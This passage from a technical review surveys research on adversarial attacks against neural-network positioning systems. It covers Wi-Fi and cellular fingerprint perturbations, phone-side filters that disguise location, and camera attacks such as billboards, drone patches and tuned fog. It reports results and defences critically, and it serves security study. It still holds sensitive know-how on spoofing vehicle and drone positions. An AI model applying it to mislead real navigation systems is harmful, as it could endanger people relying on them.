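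Keeping a positioning model secret on a server offers limited protection for the same reason, particularly if the attacker can walk through the building and record their own survey. Haldar and Song also describe how an attacker can train a second network to output perturbations directly. Once trained, this network produces a new perturbation for each input without access to the target's gradients and without PGD's repeated gradient calculations.

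## How far can Wi-Fi and cellular positioning be pushed?

Published attacks on Wi-Fi and cellular positioning networks have added between ten centimetres and about 200 metres to the position error. The size of the mapped area and the share of the input that the attacker can change explain more of this range than the choice of attack algorithm, which explains little. An attacker who edits stored data can usually change the whole input, but one who has to transmit the change by radio can alter much less of it.

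### A 200-metre error from a 2-decibel change

In 2021, Patil and colleagues attacked networks trained on UJIIndoorLoc, the public survey with 520 access points. More than 20 people carrying 25 devices recorded it in three campus buildings with 13 floors between them. The researchers split 19,937 fingerprints between training and validation, and kept another 1,111, collected four months later, as a test set. Their regression network is small by today's standards, with six hidden layers of at most 200 units, and it outputs longitude and latitude. The attacker has white-box access and edits the stored fingerprint directly, so every one of the 520 entries can change. At a budget of 0.02, or about 2 decibels, the mean errors in metres were:

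| Attack | Validation data | Test data, four months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.62 | 11.83 |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 168.72 | 170.41 |
| Momentum iterative method (MIM) | 208.63 | 204.63 |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 211.27 | 207.70 |

The survey's coordinates span roughly 400 by 270 metres. If the phones were evenly spread across that rectangle, a system that ignored the signal and always reported the centre would be wrong by about 130 metres on average. The attacked network did considerably worse than that. This can happen because the attacker pushes the output away from the true position and nothing in the network confines the output to the campus.

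FGSM moved the output by at least 161 metres on average. That is 31 centimetres for each of the 520 inputs, or about 15 centimetres per decibel, so no single access point has to matter much. Walking less than 3 metres can change a reading by 2 decibels, so nearly all of the error comes from the network rather than from real ambiguity in the signal.

PGD caused a quarter more error than FGSM, which suggests that the network is moderately nonlinear. It also suggests that the experiment did not use the PGD formula printed in the paper, because that formula produces much smaller perturbations, which would be unlikely to do more damage. The code probably used the signs of the gradients, which would make the perturbations of the three attacks comparable in size.

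The same budget cut the validation accuracy of a second network, which predicts the building and floor, from 98% to between 7% and 9%. Random guessing among 13 labels would achieve about the same. Larger budgets barely changed the classifier's accuracy further, but the position error kept growing.

Part of the damage may depend on inputs that no phone would produce. Patil and colleagues say that readings normally range from −104 to 0 decibels relative to one milliwatt, and give −109 as an example of a missing or extremely weak signal. If −109 becomes 0 after rescaling, an increase of 0.02 turns "no signal" into a reading of about −107, which is weaker than anything in the normal range. Most entries in any one fingerprint are "no signal" entries. The published averages do not show how much of the 200 metres would remain if the attacker could alter only the access points that the phone detects.

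### Smaller errors from a weighted average

A team that overlaps with Patil's found far smaller errors a year later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors*, attacked and defended a Wi-Fi system called AdvLoc. It arranges channel state information (CSI) as a small image, 30 by 30 with three layers. Two layers hold estimates of the angle at which the signal arrives, and one holds signal strength. A standard image classifier then scores how closely the image resembles each surveyed point, and the system averages the points using those scores as weights:

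$$\hat T=\sum_i p_i\,t_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is the position of surveyed point $i$ and $p_i$ its score, and the scores sum to 1. Suppose a corridor has surveyed points at 0, 1.8 and 3.6 metres, with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimate is 0.54 metres. An attacker who reverses the scores moves it to 3.06 metres, but no perturbation can move it past 3.6 metres. The estimate stays inside the region that the surveyed points enclose, so the size of that region limits the error.

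Wang and colleagues tested the system in an 8 by 24 metre corridor area and a cluttered computer laboratory, both with surveyed points 1.8 metres apart. They measured errors at the surveyed points and at new points absent from the training data. In the laboratory, FGSM with the largest budget, 1, raised the mean error at surveyed points from 0.47 to 2.08 metres, and MIM raised it to 2.36. At new points, FGSM raised the mean error only from 2.28 to 2.61 metres. A budget of 1 visibly distorts the CSI image, while changes below 0.4 are hard to see.

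The corridor was harder to attack. FGSM raised the average error at new points from about 1.35 to 1.52 metres. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the clear path between transmitter and receiver, which makes signals from different places easier to tell apart. In the laboratory, furniture blocks most direct paths and the received signal is a mixture of reflections.

They also tried three other kinds of attack. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the third attack shifts and rotates the CSI image. All three cut the share of correctly identified surveyed points to 13% or less in the corridor and below 6.5% in the laboratory. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner raised the corridor error at new points to more than 2 metres. Label accuracy can therefore collapse while the position error grows by less than a metre, since the wrong label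 may belong to a neighbouring point.

These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The gradient attacks increase the classifier's loss, which depends only on the probability assigned to the correct point. Shifting that probability to a neighbouring point raises the loss as much as shifting it to the far end of the room. An attacker who maximised the distance between the true and reported positions would favour the far end.

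Black-box attacks through a substitute network had less effect. They raised the error at new points by at most about 0.25 metres in the laboratory and hardly changed it in the corridor. Little of the attack carried over, even though the substitute was the same type of network, only deeper.

Wang and colleagues then used adversarial training, giving equal weight to the loss on clean and on attacked inputs:

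$$\tilde L=\tfrac12 L(x,y)+\tfrac12 L(x+\eta,y),$$

where $y$ is the correct surveyed point and $\eta$ is a perturbation from one chosen attack. Training on FGSM examples worked well against FGSM. In the laboratory, the largest budget then added only about 0.04 metres at new points, and the error at surveyed points was 0.70 metres instead of 2.08. Training against MIM or PGD helped in the corridor, but in the laboratory it did not reduce those attacks' errors at new points. On clean inputs, the trained networks identified the surveyed points almost as accurately as the original.

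It is less certain whether training against one attack protects against another. Wang and colleagues say it does not, but their source is a 2016 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio on image classifiers. In their own results, Wang and colleagues report location errors for each trained network only under the attack used to train it.

### A phone that hides its own position

Boora, Wang and Mao, from the same circle of researchers, gave an early figure for cellular positioning in their 2022 conference paper, *Robust Massive MIMO Localization Using Neural ODE in Adversarial Environments*. In one example, a perturbation with a budget of 0.01 raised the error from 0.07 metres to 3.97 metres. This network outputs coordinates directly, so no set of surveyed points limits the error. But this is a single example, and the signals were simulated by tracing radio paths through models of streets and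 a conference room.

*Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) uses real measurements and treats the phone's owner as the attacker. A base station has to measure channel state information (CSI) to decode a phone's data, so a phone cannot communicate without revealing information about where it is. The operator or a stranger within range can use this information to locate the phone without asking. Huang and colleagues wanted to let the phone disguise its position while its data still gets through.

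In their scheme the phone passes everything it sends through a short filter, which acts like a set of artificial echoes. At each frequency $w$, the base station then measures

$$\hat h_w=p_w\,h_w,$$

where $h_w$ is the effect of the real path and $p_w$ that of the filter. Because the phone filters its data in the same way, the base station can correct for both effects together and decode the message as usual. The filter has to be short enough for the combined echoes to fit within the guard time that the standard already provides.

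To choose the filter, a phone with white-box knowledge maximises

$$\|\hat x-\hat x_{\text{adv}}\|^2+\lambda R\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p\|=1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the positions reported without and with the filter, $R$ is the data rate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the data rate in the phone's objective. The constraint keeps the transmitted power constant but does not keep the filtered signal close to the original, so it is looser than the perturbation budgets in the other experiments. Some of these filters change the signal too much to count as adversarial examples in the strict sense.

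Huang and colleagues compared attacks by a phone at four levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the phone has access to the network and the current CSI. In a transfer attack, it has the CSI but must use a different network. In a pool attack, it picks at random from filters computed beforehand for other places. In a random attack, it draws the filter at random, which requires no knowledge.

The outdoor data are 22,128 measurements taken in a suburb with a 64-antenna array on a tall building. Without a filter, the mean error was about 23 metres and the median about 4, so a minority of very poor estimates already dominated the mean. A random filter of eight numbers raised the mean to 68 metres and the median to 24. Attacks with partial knowledge could push the error above 90 metres, and the white-box attack caused the largest errors.

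A robot recorded 50,000 indoor measurements in an area of 4.2 by 2.9 metres. A random filter raised the mean positioning error from about 8 centimetres to 63, and an attacker with white-box knowledge added only another 5 or 6. The filter is large and has only a few entries to align, so a random choice does nearly as well as an optimised one.

The network outputs a weighted average of grid points, as AdvLoc does with its surveyed points. Huang and colleagues call the weights a probability map. The outdoor grid limits the error to about 600 metres, and they attribute the levelling off of errors with longer filters to the map. The map cannot be the whole explanation indoors. The indoor area measures 5.1 metres from corner to corner, and a system that always output its centre would err by about 1.4 metres on average if the robot visited all parts equally. Even the white-box attack produced only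 half that error, so the filtered signal still carried useful information about position. The outdoor results also support this, since plots of the attacked estimates still follow the true layout of the area on a large scale.

The disguise costs some data capacity. The average rate per frequency is

$$R=\operatorname{mean}_{w}\,\log_2\!\big(1+\rho_w\,|p_w|^2\big),$$

where the mean runs over the frequencies that carry data, and $\rho_w$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power that frequency $w$ would have without the filter. A filter that weakens some frequencies and strengthens others usually lowers this average, because the logarithm rewards a gain less than it penalises an equal loss. Indoors, the rate fell from 3.27 bits to about 3, or 8%, for errors above 50 centimetres. Huang and colleagues consider this too small for a user to notice. They could not calculate the outdoor loss because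 they had no reliable noise measurements for that data.

Huang's team also tested what the operator could do, by training the positioning network on randomly filtered signals. This reduced the errors that the white-box attack caused, but it made the network less accurate for phones that do not use a filter, both indoors and outdoors. AdvLoc's adversarial training caused almost no such loss of accuracy, probably in part because the two teams measured accuracy differently. AdvLoc's measure is whether the network picks the right point from a set spaced 1.8 metres apart, so a loss of a few centimetres would hardly show. The same loss would be obvious in Huang's indoor network, which starts from an error of 8 centimetres.

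The training also differed in that Huang and colleagues filtered every training measurement, whereas half of AdvLoc's loss came from clean inputs. Because the filters Huang and colleagues used can reshape the whole signal, a network that learns to ignore them must also ignore much of what distinguishes one place from another.

How the system prepares CSI for the network affected both accuracy and robustness, and the better method depended on the setting. One method compares the signal with shifted copies of itself, and the other keeps only the strength of each echo. Outdoors, the first method resisted the attack better but was slightly less accurate on clean signals. Indoors, the first was more accurate on clean signals, while the second was more robust after adversarial training. An operator therefore could not safely choose a method based on results from another site.

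Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters cannot fully hide a phone's location, because connecting to a base station reveals that the phone is nearby. Networks with more closely spaced base stations narrow the position further, and the filters would probably be less effective if several stations compared measurements of the same phone. They applied the filters to recorded measurements in software, so the results do not show how well a filtered signal would work in an actual transmission.

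### Why is a transmitted change weaker than an edited one?

An attacker who edits the network's input can add any number to any entry. Wang and colleagues assume this kind of access because they consider malware on a user's device easier to arrange than an attack on an access point or over the radio channel. An attacker who has only a transmitter is limited by how a receiver measures CSI.

The receiver compares an incoming signal with a known training signal $s_k$ at each frequency $k$. If the sender multiplies that training signal by a factor $\gamma_k$, the receiver still divides by the original $s_k$, so the channel that it measures at antenna $n$ changes from $h_{n,k}$ to

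$$\gamma_k\,h_{n,k}.$$

*Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) concludes from this that the sender can scale the measurement but cannot add an arbitrary amount to it, and that every antenna receives the same factor. Ratios between antennas therefore do not change, since $\gamma_k h_{1,k}/\gamma_k h_{2,k}=h_{1,k}/h_{2,k}$. Receivers work out the angle of arrival from differences between antennas, so a single-antenna phone could not alter the two angle layers of AdvLoc's input by scaling its own signal. An attacker who edits the data can alter all three layers.

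RSSI fingerprints are difficult to attack by radio for a different reason. Changing one entry by 2 decibels is physically simple, because decibels are logarithmic and multiplying a signal's power adds a constant to its reading. But the phone in Patil's experiment receives signals from the access points, so to reproduce that attack, an attacker would have to adjust the apparent power of every access point in the fingerprint, with a pattern tuned to one phone in one place.

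In Xiao and colleagues' study, the attacker tries to make a Wi-Fi client appear to be somewhere else, for example inside an area where the access point grants connections. The attacker knows the positioning network and the client's location but not the CSI that the access point measures, so it relies on the channel being nearly the same in both directions. It multiplies the client's signal by a factor at each frequency. Noise makes every measurement slightly different, so the same factors have to work for all measurements from one spot. The factors stay within 15% of 1 and vary smoothly across frequencies, so the altered signal still looks ordinary.

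The researchers first applied the factors to signals recorded in a 12 by 18 metre meeting room. Their attacks raised the median errors of two regression networks from 0.60 and 0.54 metres to 3.30 and 3.45 metres. In targeted attacks, 74% and 72% of the estimates were within 0.75 metres of the chosen false position. The perturbation had about 11% of the signal's amplitude, or just over 1% of its power.

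They then transmitted the altered signals along a corridor. Targeted attacks succeeded 66% and 78% of the time, where success now meant that the network's estimate fell within 0.3 metres of a target 1.8 metres from the true position. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but this does not imply a large displacement, because an attack counted as a success once the error exceeded the network's usual 90th-percentile error by 0.3 metres. Xiao and colleagues do not report average errors in metres for the transmitted attacks.

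The errors of over 3 metres in the meeting room are not the maximum, because the attack's loss falls to zero once the error passes a set threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by increasing it further. For comparison, always reporting the centre of that room would give a median error of nearly 6 metres. Xiao and colleagues also tried a black-box version, which did less damage than the white-box one but at least as much as random factors with three times the permitted range.

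An outsider who wants to shift the estimated position of someone else's phone has a harder task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied such an attack, called RAFA, in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*. The attacker's signal adds to the victim's at the receiver. Because it arrives along a different path, it can change the ratios between the signals at the receiver's antennas, which a phone cannot do by scaling its own signal. But the attacker does not know the victim's signal or location, and the attacking signal changes on the way to the receiver. The attacker also shares no clock with the other devices, and so cannot control exactly how the two signals line up.

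RAFA deals with this uncertainty by looking for one perturbation that works on average over many victim signals and random misalignments. The attack was tested on DLoc, a positioning network that uses 16 antennas on four access points. It added 0.71 metres to DLoc's median error of 1.04 metres, and in 30% of cases the error grew by more than 1 metre. Random noise and an ordinary universal perturbation, which ignores the radio channel, each added less than 0.1 metres. When Liu and colleagues stopped accounting for timing, the attack lost 73% of its effect.

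Producing the 0.71 metres took an attack signal with about half the power of the victim's, which is not a subtle change. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on DLoc using recorded measurements. The only attack they actually transmitted was a companion one, on a network that predicts the state of a communication channel. For that network, a simulated attacker who knew the exact input lowered prediction quality by 11 decibels, compared with 7.8 for one who did not. They conclude that the radio channel offers some natural protection.

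The number of values under the attacker's control gives a rough sense of the gap between edited and transmitted changes:

| Study | Where the change enters | Size of the network's input | Values the attacker can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Stored fingerprint | 520 | 520 |
| Wang and colleagues | Stored CSI image | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Xiao and colleagues, corridor | Client's own signal | 104 | 52 |
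| Huang and colleagues, outdoors | Phone's own signal | 117,602 | Up to 32 (16 complex numbers) |
| Liu and colleagues, DLoc | Outsider's signal | Readings from 16 antennas at each frequency | One complex number per frequency |

The damage depends on more than how many input values the attacker controls. The phone in Huang's attack sets the fewest values relative to the size of the input, yet it causes errors of tens of metres because it is allowed to change the signal drastically and the area is large. Where the model runs also matters. The attacks by Xiao and Huang suit systems in which the network measures the phone's transmissions, as in cases 3a and 3b of the 3GPP scheme. When the phone takes the measurements, changing its transmissions does not affect the estimated position, so the attacker has to interfere with incoming signals or with the phone's software.

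### Newer measurements

The experiments so far date from 2021 to 2023, and most use small networks and one or two sites. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, November 2025) tested physical limits more broadly, on tasks related to positioning. The researchers used four public datasets to attack five types of network that recognise a person's activity or identity from CSI. They ran each attack twice, once with only a limit on the perturbation's total energy, and once with the perturbation also forced to vary smoothly over frequency and time and to follow the natural correlation between antennas.

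These restrictions made white-box attacks on activity recognition much less successful. Averaged over networks and budgets, the success rate fell from 54% to 27% on laboratory data and from 75% to 19% on data from ordinary homes and offices. For a single perturbation meant to work on every input, it fell from 59% to 30% on the laboratory data and from 72% to 21% on the home and office data. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that results from unrestricted digital attacks substantially overestimate the danger from real transmissions.

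That conclusion is plausible for positioning, and it fits the difference between Patil's results and RAFA's. But the 2025 attacks were also digital, using mathematical restrictions in place of a real radio channel, and their results varied widely between networks and attack budgets. Xiao and colleagues transmitted their attacks under real physical limits and still succeeded most of the time against networks that the attacker knew. Restrictions seem to rule out many of the easiest perturbations but leave some effective ones.

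Attacks on identity recognition mostly failed, with or without the restrictions. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes take this as evidence that vulnerability depends on the task. However, their attacks on activity recognition only had to cause some wrong answer, while those on identity had to produce a particular person's label. Targeted attacks like these are generally harder, so the failures could be due to the task, the type of attack, or both.

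Their results on network design also conflict with AdvLoc's. The simplest of the five designs, a network of fully connected layers, was the most robust on average. Wang and colleagues had found that a plain three-layer convolutional network was much easier to attack than a deeper one. In the laboratory, the three-layer network's accuracy at surveyed points fell below 10% at a budget of 0.4. The two studies used different tasks, inputs and budgets, so neither result settles whether a larger positioning network would be safer.

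*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, still discusses the older AdvLoc and RAFA experiments when it covers indoor localisation. Testing transmitted attacks on networks of current size in more than one building, and reporting the results in metres, would show how much of Patil's 200 metres an attacker could achieve in practice.

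## How far can camera-based positioning be pushed?

An attacker can try to mislead a positioning system by placing a pattern in the camera's view, without touching the device or its data. In a simulated city, a patterned billboard moved a car's estimated position by up to 33 metres. A much larger pattern on a building more than doubled the drift in a simulated drone's estimate of its own motion. Editing the images directly raised a place-recognition system's error rate from 18% to 63%. Printed patterns have also worked against real cameras, but in tabletop tests rather than on a street.

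### A billboard that makes a car miss its turn

In *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks*, Brand, Naeh and Teitelman (2022) attacked a network that regresses a car's position and heading from one forward-facing image. They rendered 100,000 street images from an area of about 1.4 by 1.1 kilometres and trained the network on 90% of them. Its mean position error was 28.6 metres on the training images and 30.4 metres on the rest. The network was similarly imprecise on both sets, so it had not simply memorised its training images. The streets in this city are about 50 metres wide, so a 30-metre error can place a car that is in the middle of the road among the buildings.

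The car is supposed to turn right at an intersection. Its navigation module must announce the turn while the car is between two lines across the road. The first line marks where the car should start preparing, and the second marks the last point for a safe turn. The attacker puts a billboard on the pavement before the intersection and tries to make the estimated position lag behind the true one. If the estimate is still short of the first line when the car passes the second, the car drives straight on.

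The pattern is a grid of 16 by 16 coloured squares. The researchers optimised it by trial and error, because computing gradients through the software that renders the whole city was impractical on their hardware. The algorithm changes the colours in a small part of the pattern, pastes the result into a set of street images, and keeps the change if the score improves. After several failures in a row, it accepts a worse pattern and continues from there. The attack is black-box because it needs only the network's outputs.

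A simple squared-distance score produced patterns that worked very well on a few images and failed on the rest. Brand and colleagues replaced it with

$$V=\frac{1}{(n_B+n_F)^2}\Big(n_B\sum_{j}|\Delta^B_j|^{\alpha}-n_F\sum_{j}|\Delta^F_j|^{\alpha}\Big),\qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

where $n_B$ and $n_F$ count the images whose predicted position moves backward or forward, and each $\Delta$ is the distance between the predicted and true positions. With $\alpha=0.5$, two images that are each 25 metres back score 5. One image 100 metres back and another 1 metre forward score only 2.25. The formula therefore rewards moderate shifts in the same direction over a single spectacular one.

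The researchers tested the finished pattern on 40 images along the approach. When the car crossed the first line, the module's estimate was about 17 metres behind the car. The estimate had still not reached that line when the car passed the last safe turning point. With a black, white or randomly coloured billboard, the module registered the intersection in time. From 60 metres before the intersection, the pattern shifted the estimate further back than the black billboard did, by up to 33 metres.

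The controls rule out the explanation that any billboard would have confused the network. But Brand and colleagues designed and tested the pattern on one street, against one imprecise network. They also checked the module's estimates on rendered images without simulating the car's steering.

### Why does a 33-metre shift matter when the error is already 30?

The largest shift is about the same size as the network's ordinary error. Ordinary errors, however, point in different directions from image to image, so smoothing removes some of them. The navigation module fits a straight line through the current prediction and the previous seven, and takes the newest end of that line as the car's position. If the errors along the road are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictions are evenly spaced, the variance at the end of a line through $n$ points is

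$$\sigma^2\,\frac{4n-2}{n(n+1)},$$

or about $0.42\,\sigma^2$ for eight points. Errors with a standard deviation of 20 metres shrink to 13. A plain average would reduce them to 7 metres, but it would trail behind a moving car.

Shifting all eight predictions back by 33 metres shifts the fit back by the same amount. A shift that grows at a steady rate also carries over in full, because adding a straight line to the predictions adds the same line to the fit. Smoothing therefore helps the attacker, since it removes some of the noise without reducing the shift. It probably removes less noise than this calculation suggests, because neighbouring images look alike and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

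The direction of the error also matters. An error of 33 metres along the road makes the module announce the turn too late, whereas the same error sideways might not affect the timing. The shift grew gradually as the car approached, without a jump, but the estimate still fell 33 metres behind within 60 metres of driving. The estimated position therefore moved less than half as far as the real car. A sensor that counts wheel rotations would have revealed this large discrepancy, but the simulated system used only the camera.

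### What viewpoint, lighting and motion do to a pattern

An attacker who edits an image decides the value of every pixel. A pattern in the scene reaches the camera at a different size, angle and brightness in each frame. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, describe the effect as

$$I_P=H(P)\,(I_1-I_0)+I_0,$$

calculated separately for each pixel. Here $P$ is the pattern, and $H$ warps it to the shape that it has from the camera's viewpoint. $I_0$ and $I_1$ are the images that the camera would record if the whole patch were black or white. Suppose that, in shade, the black patch has a brightness of 0.1 and the white one 0.5. A pattern value of 0.75 then appears as 0.4, and the attacker has only 40% of the full brightness range to work with. Outside the patch the two images are identical, so nothing changes there.

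The attacker can calculate $I_P$ for many frames and look for one pattern that works across all of them. Coarse patterns such as Brand's 16 by 16 grid have an advantage because a distant billboard covers too few pixels to show fine detail. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) handles movement differently, optimising several patches for several positions in a drone's camera image to steer the network's output to chosen values.

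Symmetry can make a pattern look the same from different viewpoints. In *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) built discs from 12 identical wedges. Such a disc looks the same each time the camera moves 30 degrees around it, so it gives almost no clue about which side the camera is on. The researchers optimised the wedge on rendered scenes against DUSt3R, a network that predicts three-dimensional points from pairs of images, and limited the wedge's colours to those a printer can reproduce. They then printed discs with a radius of 15 or 20 centimetres, placed 24 different objects on them, and photographed each object from five directions.

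The researchers' accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and averages over angular tolerances up to 30 degrees. DUSt3R scored 0.95 on an ordinary desktop texture, 0.31 on a symmetric disc made from the same texture without any optimisation, and 0.00 on the optimised disc. A related network, MASt3R, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Four other networks started between 0.43 and 0.61 and fell to between 0.07 and 0.17, although the researchers had optimised the disc only for DUSt3R.

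The unoptimised disc caused much of the damage, so some of the error comes from real ambiguity in the scene rather than a weakness of the networks. The object on the disc and the room around it still showed where each camera was, but the networks depended heavily on the background. The cameras were also only 20 to 50 centimetres away, and the disc covered a large part of each image. On a street, a single pattern would rarely fill so much of a vehicle's view.

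If the pattern is on a screen, the attacker can also move it. In *DAP* (2025), Zhang and Mori placed a patch at a vulnerable point in a simulated scene and moved its content steadily in one direction. This caused serious deviations in visual odometry systems that track distinctive image points. Such a system infers its own motion from how those points move, so it may mistake the content's movement for its own.

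### How errors build up over a route

Brand's network calculates each position from a single image, so the error ends soon after the billboard leaves the camera's view. Visual odometry estimates the camera's motion between consecutive images and adds these motions up, so an early error remains in every later position. A single heading error of 5 degrees puts the estimate 8.7 metres off after 100 metres of straight travel, even if every later step is perfect. Random errors across many steps mostly cancel, but errors in a consistent direction add up. *Scene-Agnostic Pose Regression for Visual Localization* aims to avoid this accumulation, among other weaknesses, on routes that never return to a known place.

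Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, a visual odometry network. They rendered 100 drone flights of about 10 metres each towards a building with a 30-metre-square pattern on its side. The pattern filled 22% of the image on average. They also inserted patterns into footage from a real drone flying in an indoor arena. The table converts their results, which they give as percentages of the distance travelled, into metres:

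| Test | Distance flown | Error without attack | Error with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, a separate pattern for each route | 10 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Rendered, one pattern for all routes | 10 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Rendered, one pattern on unseen routes | 10 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Rendered, drone steers by its own estimate | 45 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Real footage, one pattern on unseen routes | 1.56 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

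The researchers gave the network the true length of every step, so the attack could only change its direction. On a straight 10-metre route, an error of 10.3 metres corresponds to a constant heading error of about 62 degrees. The largest possible error would be 20 metres, if the estimated path ran in the opposite direction.

Random patterns, and random rearrangements of the adversarial one, slightly reduced the error, which shows that the adversarial pattern's effect came from the arrangement of its colours. Size also mattered. On unseen routes, a pattern that filled 10% of the image raised the error to 4.8 metres, while one that filled 7.5% raised it to 3.1 metres, hardly more than the error without a pattern. The pattern in the real footage filled about 9%, which may partly explain its weaker effect.

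When the simulated drone steered by its own estimates, the pattern increased the error by only 12%. Even without the pattern, the system was so inaccurate over 45 metres that an attack could add little error, and Nemcovsky and colleagues had optimised the patterns on much shorter flights. They warn that such patterns could push a vehicle onto a collision course. Their measurements show faster drift, but are only weak evidence that an attacker could steer a drone that is navigating by itself.

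### Sending a robot to the wrong stored image

An attack on visual place recognition changes which stored image matches best, so the estimated position does not drift gradually. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, Li and Shang (2026) attacked a version that compresses its image descriptions so that a robot can search them quickly.

A network turns the image into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The system splits the vector into eight parts and replaces each part with the nearest of 256 stored reference vectors. Identifying one of 256 vectors takes 8 bits, so the whole image becomes a 64-bit code. The system then finds the stored image with the closest code and uses that image's coordinates as the robot's position.

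Choosing the nearest reference vector blocks a gradient attack, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the choice the same and the slope is zero. Li and Shang replace the choice with probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\tau\langle f,c_k\rangle)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\tau\langle f,c_j\rangle)}.$$

Here $f$ is one part of the image's vector, $c_k$ is a reference vector, and a larger $\tau$ concentrates the probability on fewer reference vectors. The probabilities change smoothly with the image, so the attacker can follow their gradients. One version of the attack lowers the probability of the original reference vector, another changes the whole set of probabilities as much as possible, and the strongest combines the two. The printed formula for the second version has the wrong sign, since minimising it would bring the attacked probabilities closer to the clean ones. The results suggest that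 the code moved them further apart.

The attack is white-box and may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Li and Shang tested it on Pittsburgh250k, with 250,000 street images, and Tokyo 24/7, with 76,000. They counted an answer as correct if the best match was within 25 metres of the true position. With one of their three image networks, ResNet18, the percentages of correct answers on Pittsburgh250k were:

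| Attack | 16-bit code | 32-bit code | 64-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 64.8 | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 51.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Combined attack | 36.9 | 47.1 | 54.8 |

On Tokyo 24/7, the combined attack reduced the score for 64-bit codes from 82.2% to 49.7%. Longer codes helped on both datasets, but the system remained vulnerable. These percentages do not measure how far the position moved, because a match 26 metres away counts the same as one on the other side of the city.

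Li and Shang also disturbed the internal features of 11 other place-recognition networks. In this test, which used Pittsburgh images, the share of correct answers fell by 9 to 21 percentage points. An attacker without access to the software may be unable to produce the disturbed features with any real image. The same caution applies to *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025), whose main attacks also change features digitally.

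Finally, they ran the attack on a wheeled robot and a drone moving outdoors, each with 500 stored images. Position errors, checked against GPS, were largest under the combined attack. The researchers injected the perturbation into the positioning software rather than placing it in the scene. They did this once a second, while the robots matched ten images a second. If each injection affected only one image, nine in ten matches were clean, and a filter that discards isolated jumps might have removed much of the error.

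### Fog that a generator has tuned

A large perturbation can still look natural. Machiraju and Balasubramanian attacked steering networks with a fog generator trained on about 3,700 sunny and 3,700 foggy road images, and a second network checked whether its results resembled real fog. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 55 of 255 brightness steps, nearly seven times the limit in Li and Shang's attack.

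Ten people compared the images with photographs of real fog, and in about 48% of their judgements they accepted the fog in the images as real enough. Compared with fog from the same kind of generator trained without regard to steering, the tuned fog changed the steering angle by an average of 1.09 radians for one of the two steering networks and 0.76 radians for the other. This comparison separates the effect of the tuning from the effect of fog in general.

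Training on the generated fog reduced the first network's average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians. The test images came from the same generator, so the result does not show how the network would perform in real fog or against a new attack. *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also identifies varied appearance in the training images as the key to robustness in pose regression. The "adversarial" in its title refers to a training method, not an attack.

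Nobody can arrange real fog pixel by pixel, so the steering experiment is a stress test rather than a practical attack. Dense fog can also hide the landmarks that localisation needs, which makes some of the error unavoidable. A more direct test for positioning is to increase the fog until the system fails. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) does this for seven simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) systems, which build a map while tracking a position in it. The software sets the fog by visibility in metres and searches for the level at which each system fails. It does not tune the fog to a particular network, so the results apply to bad weather rather than deliberate attacks.

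### Do geometric checks limit the damage?

When a network outputs a pose directly, there is nothing within a single answer to check. Scene coordinate regression allows a check because the network predicts many points from patches of the image, which a solver can compare, as *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025) describes. The solver typically picks a few points at random, computes the pose they imply, and counts how many of the other points fit it. After many tries, it keeps the pose that fits the most points.

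Suppose a billboard corrupts 20% of the points. A random set of four points has a $0.8^4$, or 41%, chance of being clean, so ten tries will almost certainly include a clean set. The correct pose then fits the other 80% of the points, and the solver discards the billboard's points. A small pattern should therefore do less harm here than in Brand's experiment, unless it also corrupts points outside its edges.

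A perturbation of the whole image could defeat this check. The place where a point appears in the image depends on $X_i-C$, the difference between the point's position and the camera's. If an attacker shifts every predicted point by the same vector $t$, the solver finds a camera position of $C+t$, because

$$(X_i+t)-(C+t)=X_i-C.$$

The position is wrong by the full length of $t$, but all the points are still perfectly consistent with one another. The check tests only this consistency, so it doesn't detect the error. It is unknown whether a small perturbation can produce such a uniform shift.

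Ding's results show this concern is realistic. DUSt3R combines the points from all its images in a common coordinate system before estimating the camera poses, but its accuracy still fell to zero. The symmetric disc misled the network in a similar way from every side, so the fitting step could not isolate a few bad points.

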